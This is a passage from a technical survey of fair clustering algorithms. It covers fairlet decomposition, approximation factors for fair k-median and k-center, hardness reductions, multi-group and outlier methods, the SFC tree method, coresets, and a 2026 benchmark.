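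For pairs, running the second step twice, once with every red point as representative and once with every blue point, and keeping the result with the lower cost restores the $1+\beta$ bound. Let $c(x)$ be the centre of point $x$ in the lowest-cost ordinary clustering. The copies of the red points cost at most $2\sum_{x\ \text{red}} d(x,c(x))$, and the copies of the blue points cost at most $2\sum_{x\ \text{blue}} d(x,c(x))$. These bounds add up to twice the cost of the ordinary clustering, which is at most 2·OPT, so the smaller of the two costs is at most OPT. The matching costs the same in both runs. Choosing each pair's representative by coin flip gives the same bound on average.

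The k-median algorithm must also be allowed to place its centres at any data point. If it can choose only among the representatives, the best centre may be unavailable, and the lowest cost of clustering the representatives can double again.

The argument with two runs works only when the fairlets are pairs. A star has one central point and up to $t'$ others, and if the central point is far from the cluster centre, it can carry up to $t'+1$ copies. For stars, Bercea and colleagues avoid copies. They first run ordinary k-median on the original points. They then assign every point in a fairlet to the centre of one of its points, chosen to minimise the distance from the fairlet's representative to that point plus the distance from that point to its centre. Applying the triangle inequality twice shows that the resulting cost is at most twice the fairlet cost plus the cost of the ordinary clustering,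 which gives a factor of $2\alpha+\beta$.

### What better k-median algorithms change

The best value of $\beta$ is now much lower than 2.73. Byrka, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Iterative Randomized Rounding for k-Median in General and Euclidean Metrics* that it fell from 2.73 to 2.675, then to 2.613, and then to $2+\varepsilon$ with *A (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithm for Metric k-Median* (2025). Several teams got below 2 in October 2026. Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) reached 1.95 in *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I*, and they report that OpenAI announced an algorithm with factor $1+2/e+\varepsilon$, about 1.74, on October 6.

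Improving on that last factor is NP-hard for k-median in general. A month later, Hajiaghayi, Mahdian and Mirrokni (2026) used OpenAI's central inequality to design algorithms for a related problem in *Metric Facility Location at the Approximation Threshold*, and included their own proof of the inequality.

The table shows what this does to fair k-median, leaving out $\varepsilon$. For stars, $\alpha$ is $t'$.

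| Bound | $\beta$ | 1:1 | 1:2 | 1:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t'+\beta$, as stated in 2017 | 2.73 | 3.73 | 4.73 | 12.73 |
| $t'+\beta$ | 1.74 | 2.74 | 3.74 | 11.74 |
| $2t'+\beta$, from Bercea and colleagues | 1.74 | 3.74 | 5.74 | 21.74 |
| $t'+(t'+1)\beta$, from Backurs and colleagues | 1.74 | 4.47 | 7.21 | 29.09 |

At ratio 1:1 the improvement is substantial, and the figure of 2.74 with two runs is fully proved. At 1:10 the new algorithms help little, because they reduce only $\beta$ and the fairlets still contribute 10. For the two columns on the right, the third row gives the safe figures, because the argument for $t'+\beta$ does not account for the copies.

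The guarantee is slightly better for points in Euclidean space, where Byrka and colleagues prove a factor of 1.71955, which lowers the 1:1 figure to 2.72. K-means has much weaker guarantees because squared distances obey only a relaxed triangle inequality. Bercea and colleagues prove a factor of $4\beta(\alpha+1)+\alpha$. This is about 30 even with optimal pairs ($\alpha=1$) and the best current Euclidean k-means factor ($\beta=11/3+\varepsilon$, from Byrka and colleagues).

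For pairs, the best possible approximation factor lies between about 1.37 and the current method's 2.74. The lower limit follows from the twin construction, which shows that fair k-median at ratio 1:1 is at least as hard as ordinary k-median. When any data point may be a centre, the best known hardness bound for ordinary k-median is $1+1/e$, about 1.37, as Anand and Lee (2024) note in *Separating k-Median from the Supplier Version*. The bound of $1+2/e$ applies when the candidate centres are a separate set.

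### Why the growth with t' is hard to remove

Removing the factor's growth with $t'$ would settle an old open question about capacitated k-median, in which each centre may serve only a fixed number of points. For decades, the best guarantee that respects both the capacities and the number of centres has been a factor of order $\log k$. Vakilian uses a reduction by Bandyapadhyay and co-authors that turns a version of this problem, where several centres may open at the same place, into fair k-median with two colours. An exactly fair algorithm whose approximation factor is the same constant for every $t'$ would therefore give a constant factor for that version, and nobody has found one.

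Vakilian's algorithm approximates fair k-median within a factor of $O(\log k)$, independent of $t'$, and produces exactly balanced clusters. It takes its centres from an ordinary clustering, then moves points between them until every cluster is fair. The algorithm's guarantee is better than the fairlet guarantee when $t'$ is large compared with $\log k$. When $t'$ is small, the fairlet factor is a modest explicit number, whereas the $O(\log k)$ bound has an unspecified constant.

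The difficulty of bounding the k-median objective also goes away if balance may be slightly off. Bercea and colleagues prove a factor of 4.675 for k-median at any required balance, if the number of points of each colour in a cluster may miss its target by one. This is already slightly better than the 2017 factor at $t'=2$.

### Finding the best fairlets is NP-hard

For $t'>1$ the flow finds only approximately optimal fairlets, and for $t' \ge 3$ an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Chierichetti and colleagues prove that for every fixed $t' \ge 3$, finding the fairlets of ratio $1:t'$ with the lowest k-median cost is NP-hard. Finding the optimal k-median clustering with balance $1/t'$ is also NP-hard.

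The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph's nodes can be divided into groups of $t'$ so that each group contains a star, meaning one node with an edge to all the others in the group. This problem is NP-hard for $t' \ge 3$. The reduction turns a graph with $N$ nodes into a fairlet problem as follows.

1. Create one red point for every node and $N/t'$ blue points.
2. Set the distance between two red points to 1 if the graph has an edge between their nodes.
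3. Set every other distance to 2. With only the values 1 and 2, the triangle inequality always holds.

The dataset has exactly $t'$ red points for every blue one, so each fairlet must consist of one blue point and $t'$ red ones. If the red points form a star, its central node is the best representative. The other $t'-1$ red points are at distance 1 and the blue point is at distance 2, for a cost of $t'+1$. If they do not form a star, at least one more point is at distance 2 and the cost is at least $t'+2$. The total is therefore $(t'+1)N/t'$ exactly when the graph can be divided into stars, and higher otherwise. A fast algorithm for finding the cheapest fairlets would therefore also solve the graph problem quickly.

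For example, suppose $t' = 3$ and the graph is a path of six nodes. The first three nodes form a star around the second, and the last three form a star around the fifth, so the best fairlets cost 4 + 4 = 8. Now suppose the graph is a hub with five neighbours that have no edges between them. Only one fairlet can contain the hub, and it costs 4. The other contains three red points at distance 2 from each other and costs 6, so the total is 10.

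The flow counts only distances between red and blue points, which are all 2 in this construction. Every valid grouping of the path has the same flow cost of 12, so the flow may return one that splits both stars.

The reduction does not cover $t'=2$, because a star with two nodes is a single edge, and dividing a graph into edges is the perfect matching problem, which is solvable in polynomial time. The reduction also does not rule out good approximations, since the total cost may differ by only 1 between graphs that have a star division and graphs that don't.

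For k-center, Bercea and colleagues prove that even with all centres given, assigning the points to them fairly is NP-hard to approximate within any factor below 3. Their proof uses clusters with one red point for every three blue ones. It encodes the problem of choosing from a list of three-element sets so that every element is in exactly one chosen set. Each set becomes a centre, and an element is at distance 1 from the sets that contain it and 3 from the rest. If the problem has a solution, a fair assignment of cost 1 exists. Otherwise, every fair assignment costs at least 3.

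### The price of fairness

An approximation factor compares the cost of the method's clustering with that of the best fair clustering. It does not measure the price of fairness, which is the cost of the best fair clustering divided by the cost of the best ordinary one. Chierichetti and colleagues define the price of fairness as the inverse of this ratio, but with the fair cost on top, the number rises as fairness adds more to the cost.

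The price has no upper limit, as the example with two red and two blue points showed. It also depends on the number of clusters. For the earlier example with red points at 0, 1, 2 and 10 and blue points at 3, 11, 12 and 13, the lowest k-median costs are as follows.

| Clusters allowed | Ordinary cost | Cost with balance 1 | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | 3.25 |
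| 3 | 6 | 26 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 26 | 6.5 |

With one cluster, the fair and ordinary costs are equal, because the cluster contains the whole dataset and is as balanced as it can be. With more clusters, the ordinary cost keeps falling, while the fair cost stops falling at 26, the cost of the cheapest matching. Using more than four clusters would not lower the fair cost either, since each cluster needs at least one point of each colour.

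The method's cost relative to an ordinary clustering combines the price of fairness with the method's own error, and better algorithms can reduce only the error.

### The 2017 experiments

The fair cost also levelled off in the 2017 experiments, approaching the fairlet cost as $k$ grew. Chierichetti and colleagues sampled 1,000 diabetes patients, 1,000 bank customers and 600 census records, and set $t'$ to 2.

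The paper shows these results only as plots. Backurs and colleagues later read the k-median values at $k=20$ from the plots and compared them with results from their faster method, SFC.

| Dataset | 2017 fairlet cost | 2017 clustering cost | SFC fairlet cost | SFC clustering cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 9,836 | 9,909 | 2,971 | 4,149 |
| Bank | 546,000 | 555,000 | 524,000 | 603,000 |
| Census | 35.9 million | 36.5 million | 23.1 million | 24.1 million |

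The 2017 clusterings are certain to be within a factor of about 2.03 of optimal, because their final cost was less than 2% above the fairlet cost on all three datasets, and half the fairlet cost is a safe lower bound on the optimal cost. The 2017 paper describes the full fairlet cost as a lower bound, which is right for ratio 1:1. At $t'=2$, however, the flow can cost twice as much as the best fair clustering. If two red points lie almost in the same place and their blue partner is 1 away, the flow costs 2, but the fairlet costs only 1 with a red point as its representative.

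That is still much better than the worst-case guarantee. The local search in these experiments has a proven approximation factor of 5, so even the optimistic formula $t'+\beta$ gives a guarantee of only 7. Anyone who runs the method can then repeat this calculation to get a bound for their own dataset, which is often tighter than the theorem's.

The levelling-off also reflects a limit of the method, because the cost of a clustering can't fall below the cost of its fairlets with their best representatives. Any large further reduction therefore requires different fairlets. The census figures are consistent with this, as SFC's fairlet cost was 36% lower and its final clustering cost was 34% lower. But on the bank data, SFC's fairlet cost was 4% lower and its clustering cost was 9% higher, so a lower fairlet cost does not guarantee a lower clustering cost.

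The diabetes figures are probably not comparable. SFC's fairlets on this dataset have a balance of at least 0.8, so they can be split into fairlets of ratio 1:2 without increasing the cost. If both teams had used the same points and distances, the minimum-cost flow would therefore cost at most twice 2,971, or 5,942, rather than 9,836. They may have used different samples, attributes or scaling.

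## Do fairlets work for more than two groups?

Fairlets work for any number of protected groups because merging balanced clusters produces another balanced cluster. The difficulty is finding fairlets whose points are close together. Matching algorithms can do this for two groups at a 1:1 ratio, but they only form pairs, and with three groups each fairlet needs points from all three.

### When the best pairs do not fit together

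Take a town with a square street grid, where distance means walking distance along the streets, and six points.

| Group | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Red | R1 at (−10, 1) | R2 at (10, −1) |
| Blue | B1 at (0, 5) | B2 at (0, −5) |
| Green | G1 at (−10, −1) | G2 at (10, 1) |

The minimum-cost matching of red with blue joins R1 to B1 and R2 to B2, and that of blue with green joins B1 to G2 and B2 to G1. Together they give the fairlets {R1, B1, G2} and {R2, B2, G1}, which stretch across the whole town and have a k-median cost of 28 each, or 56 in total. But R1 and G1 are only 2 apart, as are R2 and G2. Keeping these pairs together and adding a blue point to each gives fairlets with a cost of 16 each, or 32 in total, which is the minimum.

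Six points are few enough to try every combination. In general, the task resembles 3-dimensional matching, the NP-hard problem of picking triples from a list so that every point is in exactly one of them.

A simple approximation is to choose one group as the anchor, match every other group to it separately, and merge the pairs that share an anchor point. In the example, using red as the anchor gives the optimal 32, while using blue gives 56, so it is worth trying each group.

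For $C$ equally large groups, this method is within a constant factor of optimal. Let $O_i$ be the total distance from group $i$ to its centres in the best fair clustering, whose cost is OPT. By the triangle inequality, matching group $j$ to anchors from group $i$ costs at most $O_i+O_j$, so all the matchings cost at most $\text{OPT}+(C-2)\,O_i$ in total. Some group has $O_i \le \text{OPT}/C$, and anchors from that group give fairlets of cost at most $(2-2/C)\,\text{OPT}$. If the whole method runs once per anchor group, averaging over the runs also accounts for the copies of the representatives, as it did for pairs. The full k-median factor is then $2-2/C+\beta$, where $\beta$ is again the factor of the ordinary algorithm. With $\beta=1.74$, this is about 3.07 for three groups and stays below 3.74 for any number of groups.

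### Exact ratios with unequal groups

Anchors also work for k-center when the ratio has the form $1:t_2:\dots:t_m$, so that each fairlet contains exactly one point of the smallest group. Rösner and Schmidt (2018), in *Privacy preserving clustering with constraints*, find such fairlets with a separate flow network for each larger group. Combining the solutions doesn't increase the largest distance, so the approximation factor is still 4, as for two groups.

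A ratio such as 2:3:3 is harder because each fairlet contains two points from the smallest group, so it has no single natural anchor. The algorithm must first divide the smallest group into pairs, which is a capacitated clustering problem. As Bercea and colleagues explain, the available algorithm for this has an approximation factor of 5, which doubles to 10 because the best centre for a pair may belong to another group. Attaching the other groups adds 2 and clustering the fairlets adds 2 more, for a total of 14.

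Bercea and colleagues lowered this factor to 5 by working without fairlets. Their algorithm spreads out a set of centres, links them in a tree, and uses a linear program to split the points between them so that each gets the right mix. It then leaves enough points at each centre for a whole number of fairlets and moves the remainder to the centre's parent in the tree. According to *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering*, no constant factor is known for k-median with exact ratios unless the groups are equally large, because capacitated k-median is unsolved.

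### Leaving some points out

Exact ratios allow only one cluster when the group sizes have no common factor, as with the 999 red and 1,001 blue points earlier. With groups of 100, 201 and 301 points, for example, the user must accept approximate ratios or leave some points out to get more than one cluster.

*Exact ratio preservation via outliers*, from July 2026, takes the second approach. By default, it sets the target ratio by dividing each group's size by the smallest group's size and rounding down. Here the target is 1:2:3, so the algorithm drops one point, called an outlier, from each of the two larger groups. It builds fairlets around the points of the smallest group and chooses the outliers so that the fairlets are as compact as possible. The resulting clusters have exactly the target ratio, and their k-center cost is at most 4 times that of the best clustering with the same ratio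 and number of outliers. For general ratios such as 2:3:3, the factor is 14.

Taking centres only from the smallest group gives the factor of 4, while allowing any retained point as a centre raises it to 8. In experiments on 385 samples from four datasets, the method had lower clustering costs than the 2017 fairlet method with randomly discarded points. Part of this gain came from the choice of centres, since the older method also improved considerably when it took centres only from the smaller group.

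The number of outliers can be large, and if the clusters are schools, each outlier is a child without a school. With groups of 100 and 199, the algorithm rounds down to a target ratio of 1:1 and drops 99 of the 299 points. Dropping one point from each group would leave 99 and 198, an exact 1:2 ratio, but the main algorithm never drops points from the smallest group. A variant that can do so handles only two groups at a 1:1 ratio, with an approximation factor of 11.

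### Capping the largest share

A looser rule limits only the largest group's share of each cluster. This suits advertising, where the points are keywords, the groups are advertisers, and a cluster doesn't need to include every advertiser. It also makes fairlets much easier to find, because a fairlet no longer has to contain every group.

With a cap of one half, any permitted cluster splits into pairs of points from different groups, plus at most one triple from three different groups. One way to find this split is to order the $n$ points by group and deal them out in turn into $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ sets. No group has more points than there are sets, so no set gets two points from the same group. A cap of $1/t$ works the same way and gives fairlets of between $t$ and $2t-1$ points.

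*Fair Correlation Clustering* (Ahmadian, Epasto and colleagues, 2020) uses these fairlets for a problem that has no distances and no fixed number of clusters. In correlation clustering, every pair of items is labeled similar or dissimilar. The goal is to minimize the number of similar pairs separated plus the number of dissimilar pairs put together. The fair version takes four steps.

1. Define the distance between two items as the number of items on which their labels disagree, counting each item as similar to itself.
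2. Find the cheapest set of cycles that covers every item, using only links between different groups (a single link used twice also counts as a cycle). Cut the cycles into pairs and triples.
3. Merge each fairlet into one node, and label the link between two nodes by majority vote.
4. Run ordinary correlation clustering on the nodes, then replace each node with its items.

The proved approximation factor is 256. The fairlets are within a factor of 24 of the best, which is the product of 2 from the cycles and 12 from translating distances back into labels. Clustering the merged nodes has a factor of 9.27, so the overall factor is $9.27 \cdot (1+24)+24 \approx 256$. This calculation uses a factor of 2.06 for ordinary correlation clustering. *Creating Robust and Fair Graph Structures for Connectivity and Clustering* (Chatterjee, 2025) gives the best current factor as 1.437, which would lower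 256 to about 186. For equal shares among $C$ groups, Ahmadian and colleagues state a factor of $16.48C^2$, but their formula gives $20.48C^2+4.12$, so the theorem seems to be missing a term.

The results in practice are far better than these factors suggest. On a collection of texts by eight Victorian authors, with the authors as groups, an ordinary local search got 24.9% of the pairs wrong. Capping each author's share of a cluster at one half raised the error to 25.5%, and requiring equal shares raised it to 32.1%. More groups make the cap easier to meet, because a cluster is less likely to have a majority group. They don't make equal shares easier, and in tests with up to 16 authors, requiring equal shares raised the error by 30% to 80%.

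### Repairing the assignment instead

The main rival to fairlets reverses the order of the work. Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering*, first run an ordinary clustering algorithm and keep its centres $S$. They then reassign the points so that group $X_i$ makes up at least a share $l_i$ and at most a share $u_i$ of every cluster. Let $z_{x,s}$ be the fraction of point $x$ that goes to centre $s$. For k-median, the reassignment is the linear program

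$$\min \sum_{x,s} d(x,s)\,z_{x,s} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s} z_{x,s}=1, \quad l_i \sum_{x \in X} z_{x,s} \le \sum_{x \in X_i} z_{x,s} \le u_i \sum_{x \in X} z_{x,s},$$

where the conditions hold for every point, centre and group, and no fraction is negative.

The proof that centres chosen without regard to fairness can still give a good fair clustering uses the same merging property as fairlets. We start from the best fair clustering and move each whole cluster to the centre in $S$ nearest its own centre. Some clusters merge, but the merged clusters still satisfy the share limits. If point $x$ has centre $c^*$ in the best fair clustering and $c$ in the ordinary one, its new distance is at most $2d(x,c^*)+d(x,c)$. Summing over all points gives an approximation factor of $\beta+2$, which is 3.74 with the best current k-median algorithm. For k-center the factor is 4.

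The remaining difficulty is that the linear program may split a point between centres. Bercea and colleagues use a line of alternating red and blue points to show that keeping points whole can greatly increase the radius. Suppose there are 101 red and 100 blue points at unit spacing, and the red share of a cluster may be at most 100/199, slightly above the dataset's own share of 101/201. If points can be split, 100 clusters of radius 1 are possible, each with one blue point and 1.01 red ones. If points must stay whole, some cluster must have more red points than blue, and it can meet the cap only if it has at least 99 blue points. That cluster covers nearly the whole line, so its radius is at least 99.

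Allowing a small violation of fairness avoids this problem. Bercea and colleagues call a clustering essentially fair if its cluster sizes, and the number of points from each group in each cluster, match those of some fair fractional clustering after each number is rounded up or down. On the line, 99 clusters of one red and one blue point and one cluster of two red points and one blue are essentially fair, and the radius is 1 again. This relaxation lowers the approximation factor for k-center to 3 and works for any number of groups, as long as each point belongs to only one.

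Bera and colleagues also allow groups to overlap, as they do when people are grouped by both sex and race. Their rounding method repeatedly solves the linear program, fixes the assignments of points that are no longer split between clusters, and drops a limit once only a few split points remain under it. If nobody belongs to more than $\Delta$ groups, each group's count in a cluster misses its limits by at most $4\Delta+3$ points, or by at most 3 if the groups don't overlap. For sex and race together, $\Delta$ is 2 and the bound is 11, but in their experiments the violation was almost always below 3. The clustering objective was at most 15% higher than for ordinary clustering with up to ten clusters. They also found that enforcing fairness for one attribute alone can make the clusters less fair for another.

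Fairlets can handle overlapping groups only by treating each combination, such as Black women, as a separate group. Two sexes and five racial categories make ten groups, and a fairlet that matches the dataset's proportions must contain members of all ten. Chatterjee, who studies how to make a given clustering fair while changing it as little as possible, also lists overlapping groups as an open problem.

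For k-means, the newest work on linear programs returns to something very like fairlets. In *A (3+ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound*, Cheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) use a linear program to divide the data into many small fair clusters, allowing a point to be split between clusters. They then run ordinary k-means on the averages of these small clusters and merge those that share a centre. A penalty discourages solutions in which averaging moves a split point away from its original position. The approximation factor is $2\beta+1+\varepsilon$, where $\beta$ is now the factor for ordinary k-means. At $\beta=11/3$ that is about 8.3, compared with about 15.3 for the method of Bera and colleagues and about 30 for fairlets of ratio 1:1. Cheng and colleagues can also assign each split point to a single cluster without increasing the k-means objective, though for groups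 that don't overlap this can violate the fairness constraints by at most 2 points. In low dimensions their factor approaches 3, and they prove that achieving a factor below 3 is NP-hard even on a line.

### What each approach gives up

| Approach | Group shares | k-center factor | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlets for $1:t_2:\dots:t_m$ | exact | 4 | all other ratios |
| Fairlets for any whole-number ratio | exact | 14 | a tight bound on cost |
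| Rounding along a tree, Bercea and colleagues | exact | 5 | a method that carries over to k-median |
| Exact ratios with outliers, $1:t_2:\dots:t_m$ | exact | 4 | some members of larger groups |
| Essentially fair clustering | counts rounded up or down | 3 | exactness, overlapping groups |
| Assignment repair, Bera and colleagues | within $4\Delta+3$ points, or 3 without overlap | 4 | exactness |

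Violations matter most in small clusters. If a group should make up two people in a cluster of 40, or 5%, an error of three can remove the group altogether. Exact methods rule this out, but they limit the number of clusters, because every cluster needs at least one member of the smallest group. This limit affected the outlier experiments with race as the protected attribute. The smallest racial groups had so few members in each sample that the algorithm could form only a few fairlets, and therefore only a few clusters.

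## Can fairlets be computed for millions of points?

The original construction can't handle millions of points, because it considers a possible link between every red point and every blue point. Schmidt, Schwiegelshohn and Sohler (2018), in *Fair Coresets and Streaming Algorithms for Fair k-means*, built 1:1 fairlets by matching on larger and larger samples of diabetes patients. A sample of 26,000 patients, half from each group, has 169 million such pairs, and at that size the computation needed more than their machine's 32 GB of memory. Ten times as many points have a hundred times as many pairs, so better code would not help for long. A sample of the 1990 US census used in later papers contains 1,191,601 women and 1,266,684 men, or about 1.5 trillion pairs, and storing one eight-byte distance for each pair would take 12 terabytes.

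Running time grows even faster than memory. Computing all the distances takes quadratic time, and the matching or flow algorithm must then search among them. Schmidt and colleagues give a worst-case time of $O(n^4 \log n)$ for one standard flow algorithm, so doubling the number of points $n$ could multiply the time by more than 16. For a ratio of $1:t'$, the flow network contains $t'$ copies of every point, so each pair needs $t'^2$ edges instead of one. In *Coresets for Clustering with Fairness Constraints*, Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi (2019) say that several early papers worked with samples because of running time. Chierichetti and colleagues, for example, used samples of 600 to 1,000 points.

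### How SFC avoids comparing pairs

SFC, a method by Backurs and colleagues, computes fairlets in close to linear time. It sorts the points into nested boxes and uses the number of red and blue points in each box to form fairlets.

1. Enclose all the points in a cube twice as wide as necessary, and shift the cube by a random amount in every dimension.
2. Cut each side of the cube into $\gamma$ equal pieces. In $d$ dimensions this gives $\gamma^d$ cells. Discard the empty ones and cut the others again in the same way, until each cell holds a single point or is very small.
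3. Turn the cells into a tree. Each cell hangs from the larger cell that contains it, by a link whose length is proportional to the larger cell's diameter.
4. Start at the top of the tree. Take as few points as possible out of the child cells, so that the points left in each child cell meet the required balance and so do the removed points as a whole.
5. Group the removed points into fairlets, then repeat steps 4 and 5 inside each child cell.

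The tree replaces the real distance between two points with the length of the path between them in the tree. This path is short if the points share a small cell, but it goes through the top of the tree if the first cut separates them, even if they are as close as 3.9 and 4.1 on a line cut at 4. The random shift makes this unlikely for any given pair of close points, but the early cuts will still separate some close pairs.

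Backurs and colleagues call the points removed in step 4 heavy. The fairlet of a heavy point spans more than one child cell, so its tree cost is roughly the diameter of the parent cell, whichever partners the point gets. The algorithm therefore only has to keep the number of heavy points low and can choose them arbitrarily within each cell. This saves a lot of time, but SFC may remove a red point from the far side of a cell even when another red point lies right next to the removed point's future partner.

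For example, suppose the required ratio is 1:2 and a node has two child cells. The left cell has 7 red and 2 blue points, and the right cell has 4 red and 5 blue. Two blue points allow at most four red ones, so three red points must leave the left cell. They can't form a fairlet by themselves, so the algorithm also takes two blue points from the right cell, which stays balanced with 4 red and 3 blue. The five heavy points form two fairlets, and the other points stay in their own cells.

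Sometimes no other cell can spare a single point of the color needed. Suppose the left cell has 5 red and 2 blue points and the right cell has 3 red and 2 blue. One red point must leave the left cell, but removing one blue point from the right would leave 3 red and 1 blue, which is too unbalanced. The points on the right form one full fairlet (two red, one blue) and one pair (one red, one blue), so the algorithm removes the pair. The pair and the red point from the left are the three heavy points, and they make a full fairlet.

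The construction takes time $O(d \cdot n \cdot \log n)$. To build the tree, the algorithm reads $d$ coordinates for each of $n$ points at each level. There are about $\log n$ levels, provided the largest distance in the data is not vastly larger than the smallest. Deciding how many points to remove takes only a few operations per cell. For the census sample with 25 features, $d \cdot n \cdot \log_2 n$ is about 1.3 billion, roughly a thousandth of the number of pairs.

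### Where the cost factor comes from

This speed comes with a much weaker guarantee. For a ratio of $b:r$, Backurs and colleagues prove that the expected fairlet cost is at most $O(d \cdot (r^8+b^8) \cdot \log n)$ times the minimum.

The terms $d$ and $\log n$ come from replacing real distances with tree distances. Take two points at distance $\delta$ and a grid whose cells have side $w$. The chance that the grid separates the points is at most the sum of their coordinate differences divided by $w$, which is at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/w$. If it does separate them, their path goes through the next larger cell, which has side $\gamma w$ and diameter $\sqrt{d}\,\gamma w$. Apart from constants, this level of the grid therefore adds at most

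$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\delta}{w} \cdot \sqrt{d}\,\gamma w = d\,\gamma\,\delta$$

to the expected tree distance. The side $w$ cancels, so every level adds the same amount, and $\log_\gamma n$ levels stretch the distance by a factor of about $d\,\gamma \log_\gamma n$.

The eighth powers come from multiplying a factor of order $r^5+b^5$ from $\gamma$ by one of order $r^3+b^3$ from the greedy removal. The algorithm may remove up to about $r^2+b^2$ times as many heavy points as necessary. It also measures each fairlet from the top of its part of the tree instead of from its best representative, which can contribute another factor of $r+b$. Each unnecessary removal also breaks up good fairlets further down the tree. The proof limits the distance added by repairing them by making every cell much smaller than its parent, which is why $\gamma$ has to be so large.

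The term $r^8+b^8$ is only 2 at ratio 1:1 and 257 at 1:2, but it is about 143 million at 9:10, where the guarantee is too weak to justify accepting a clustering. The published code also departs from the theorem by using $\gamma=2$ at every ratio, so the case for SFC depends on experiments.

The factor $d$ reflects a real weakness of grids, which can be much more likely to separate close points in high dimensions. Suppose two points differ by the same amount in every coordinate, and their distance is one twentieth of a cell's side. A randomly placed grid has about a 10% chance of separating them in 4 dimensions and a 63% chance in 400. The number of cells also grows quickly with dimension. Even with $\gamma=2$, the first cut in 25 dimensions creates 33.6 million cells, over ten times the number of people in the census sample. If the points were spread evenly over that many cells, nearly every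 point would be alone after one cut, all tree distances would be about the same, and SFC would match points almost at random.

Real data usually occupy far fewer cells, and projecting the points to fewer dimensions first can help. But Backurs and colleagues attribute their good clustering costs to the low dimension of their test data, which had two to five features.

### Measured running times

The paper gives these running times for complete datasets and 20 clusters.

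| Dataset | Points | Features | Required balance | Fairlets (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 4,520 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 7.63 |
| Census 1994 | 32,560 | 5 | 0.45 | 5.18 | 14.19 |
| Diabetes | 101,765 | 2 | 0.8 | 7.42 | 14 |
| Census 1990 | 2,458,285 | 25 | 0.5 | 349.08 | 750.09 |

Computing fairlets for 2.46 million points takes about six minutes, and the ordinary clustering afterwards takes slightly longer. Plots for samples of different sizes show that running time grows almost linearly. However, the paper reports clustering costs only for small samples, so it doesn't show how good the clusterings of the complete datasets were.

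SFC also handles only two groups. *Fair Clustering with Multiple Colors* (Böhm, Fazzone et al., 2020) extends it to any number of equally large groups by matching every group to one anchor group. Its fast k-median algorithm keeps SFC's near-linear running time and $O(d \log n)$ approximation factor. For k-center, the paper gives a simple greedy method that runs in linear time and stays within a factor of 3 of the optimum.

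### Coresets: shrinking the dataset instead

Another way to save time is to replace the dataset with a coreset, a small set of weighted points that has nearly the same clustering cost as the full data for any choice of centres. A point with weight 700 stands for 700 original points near it.

Ordinary coresets don't work for fair clustering. Suppose one half of a dataset has its red points in Paris and its blue points in Rome. With balance 1, every clustering of this half has a very large objective value, so a summary can shift points within each city without noticeably changing that value. The same is true of the other half, which has its blue points in Paris and its red points in Rome. But when we put the halves together, each city is balanced by itself, and the best fair clustering has a very small objective value. The same shifts can now change that value by a large fraction.

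Schmidt and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter definition. A fair coreset must preserve the cost, within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$, for every set of $k$ centres and every table that fixes how many points of each group go to each centre. These coresets can be computed for separate parts of the data and then joined. Because the definition covers every mix of groups, one coreset works for any required balance. Huang and colleagues recommend using it this way to compare several fairness requirements on the same data.

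To build a coreset, Schmidt and colleagues move nearby points to a common location, keeping the total movement small, and then merge each group's points at that location into one weighted point. If 700 red and 300 blue points end up at one location, the coreset gets a red point of weight 700 and a blue point of weight 300.

Each coreset point thus belongs to a single group and has balance 0, so a coreset, unlike a set of fairlets, still needs a fair clustering algorithm. But fairlets shrink the data much less. At a 1:1 ratio they only halve the dataset, while the size of a coreset can be independent of $n$.

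But the early size bounds were useless for data with many features. Huang and colleagues proved a bound of order $k^2\varepsilon^{-d}$ for each combination of groups, where $d$ is the number of features. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 25 features, $\varepsilon^{-d}$ is $10^{25}$. Bandyapadhyay, Fomin and Simonov removed the exponential dependence on $d$ in *On Coresets for Fair Clustering in Metric and Euclidean Spaces* (2020) by choosing the coreset by random sampling. Cohen-Addad, Jiang and colleagues report in *Fair Clustering in the Sliding Window Model* (2025) that about $k/\varepsilon^4$ points per combination are now enough, apart from logarithmic factors.

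Coresets were small in practice even before these proofs. On four datasets, Huang and colleagues needed 3% of the points for a 5% error in the k-median cost, and about 20% for a similar error in k-means. SFC ran 5 to 15 times as fast on a coreset as on the full data, including the 1990 census sample, even counting the time to build the coreset. For the linear-programming method of Bera and co-authors, the speed-up was 15 to 30 times.

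A small enough summary also makes slow but thorough algorithms practical. Bandyapadhyay and colleagues use theirs to get exactly fair k-median clusterings within a factor of about 3 of the optimum at any required balance. Fairlets don't guarantee a constant factor at every balance, but the running time of this algorithm grows as $(k\Gamma)^{O(k\Gamma)}$, where $\Gamma$ is the number of combinations of groups. With two groups, two clusters are manageable, but at 20 clusters the base and the exponent are both around 40.

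Summaries fail in one setting, when data arrive as a stream and only the most recent points count, for instance because a company must delete old records. Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that an algorithm that keeps the fairness requirement exact must use memory proportional to the number of recent points, however poor an approximation we accept. Their proof places all the points at just two locations. The fair cost is zero if the group counts match at each location and positive if they are off by one. To tell these cases apart, an algorithm must remember each point's location until that point expires. This memory bound no longer applies if group shares may miss their limits by a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$, and the team then runs SFC on the resulting coreset.

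### The 2026 benchmark

In May 2026, Mantuano and colleagues compared SFC with three methods of their own. Like standard k-means, all three alternate between assigning points to centres and moving each centre to the average of its points, but each assignment must also meet the required balance.

MPFC solves the assignment as an integer program, with one variable for each point-centre pair. It accepts several sensitive attributes at once and works for up to about 100,000 points.

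MS-FlowFC assigns one group at a time. The largest group goes to its nearest centres, and the sizes of the resulting clusters limit how many members of the other groups each may receive. If a cluster has 100 members of the largest group and the required balance is 1/2, it must get between 50 and 200 members of the next group. A minimum-cost flow then finds the cheapest assignment within these limits. Its network links points to centres and not to each other, so 12,790 points and 15 centres need about 192,000 links. (Rounding the limits to whole numbers can cause tiny violations of the required balance.)

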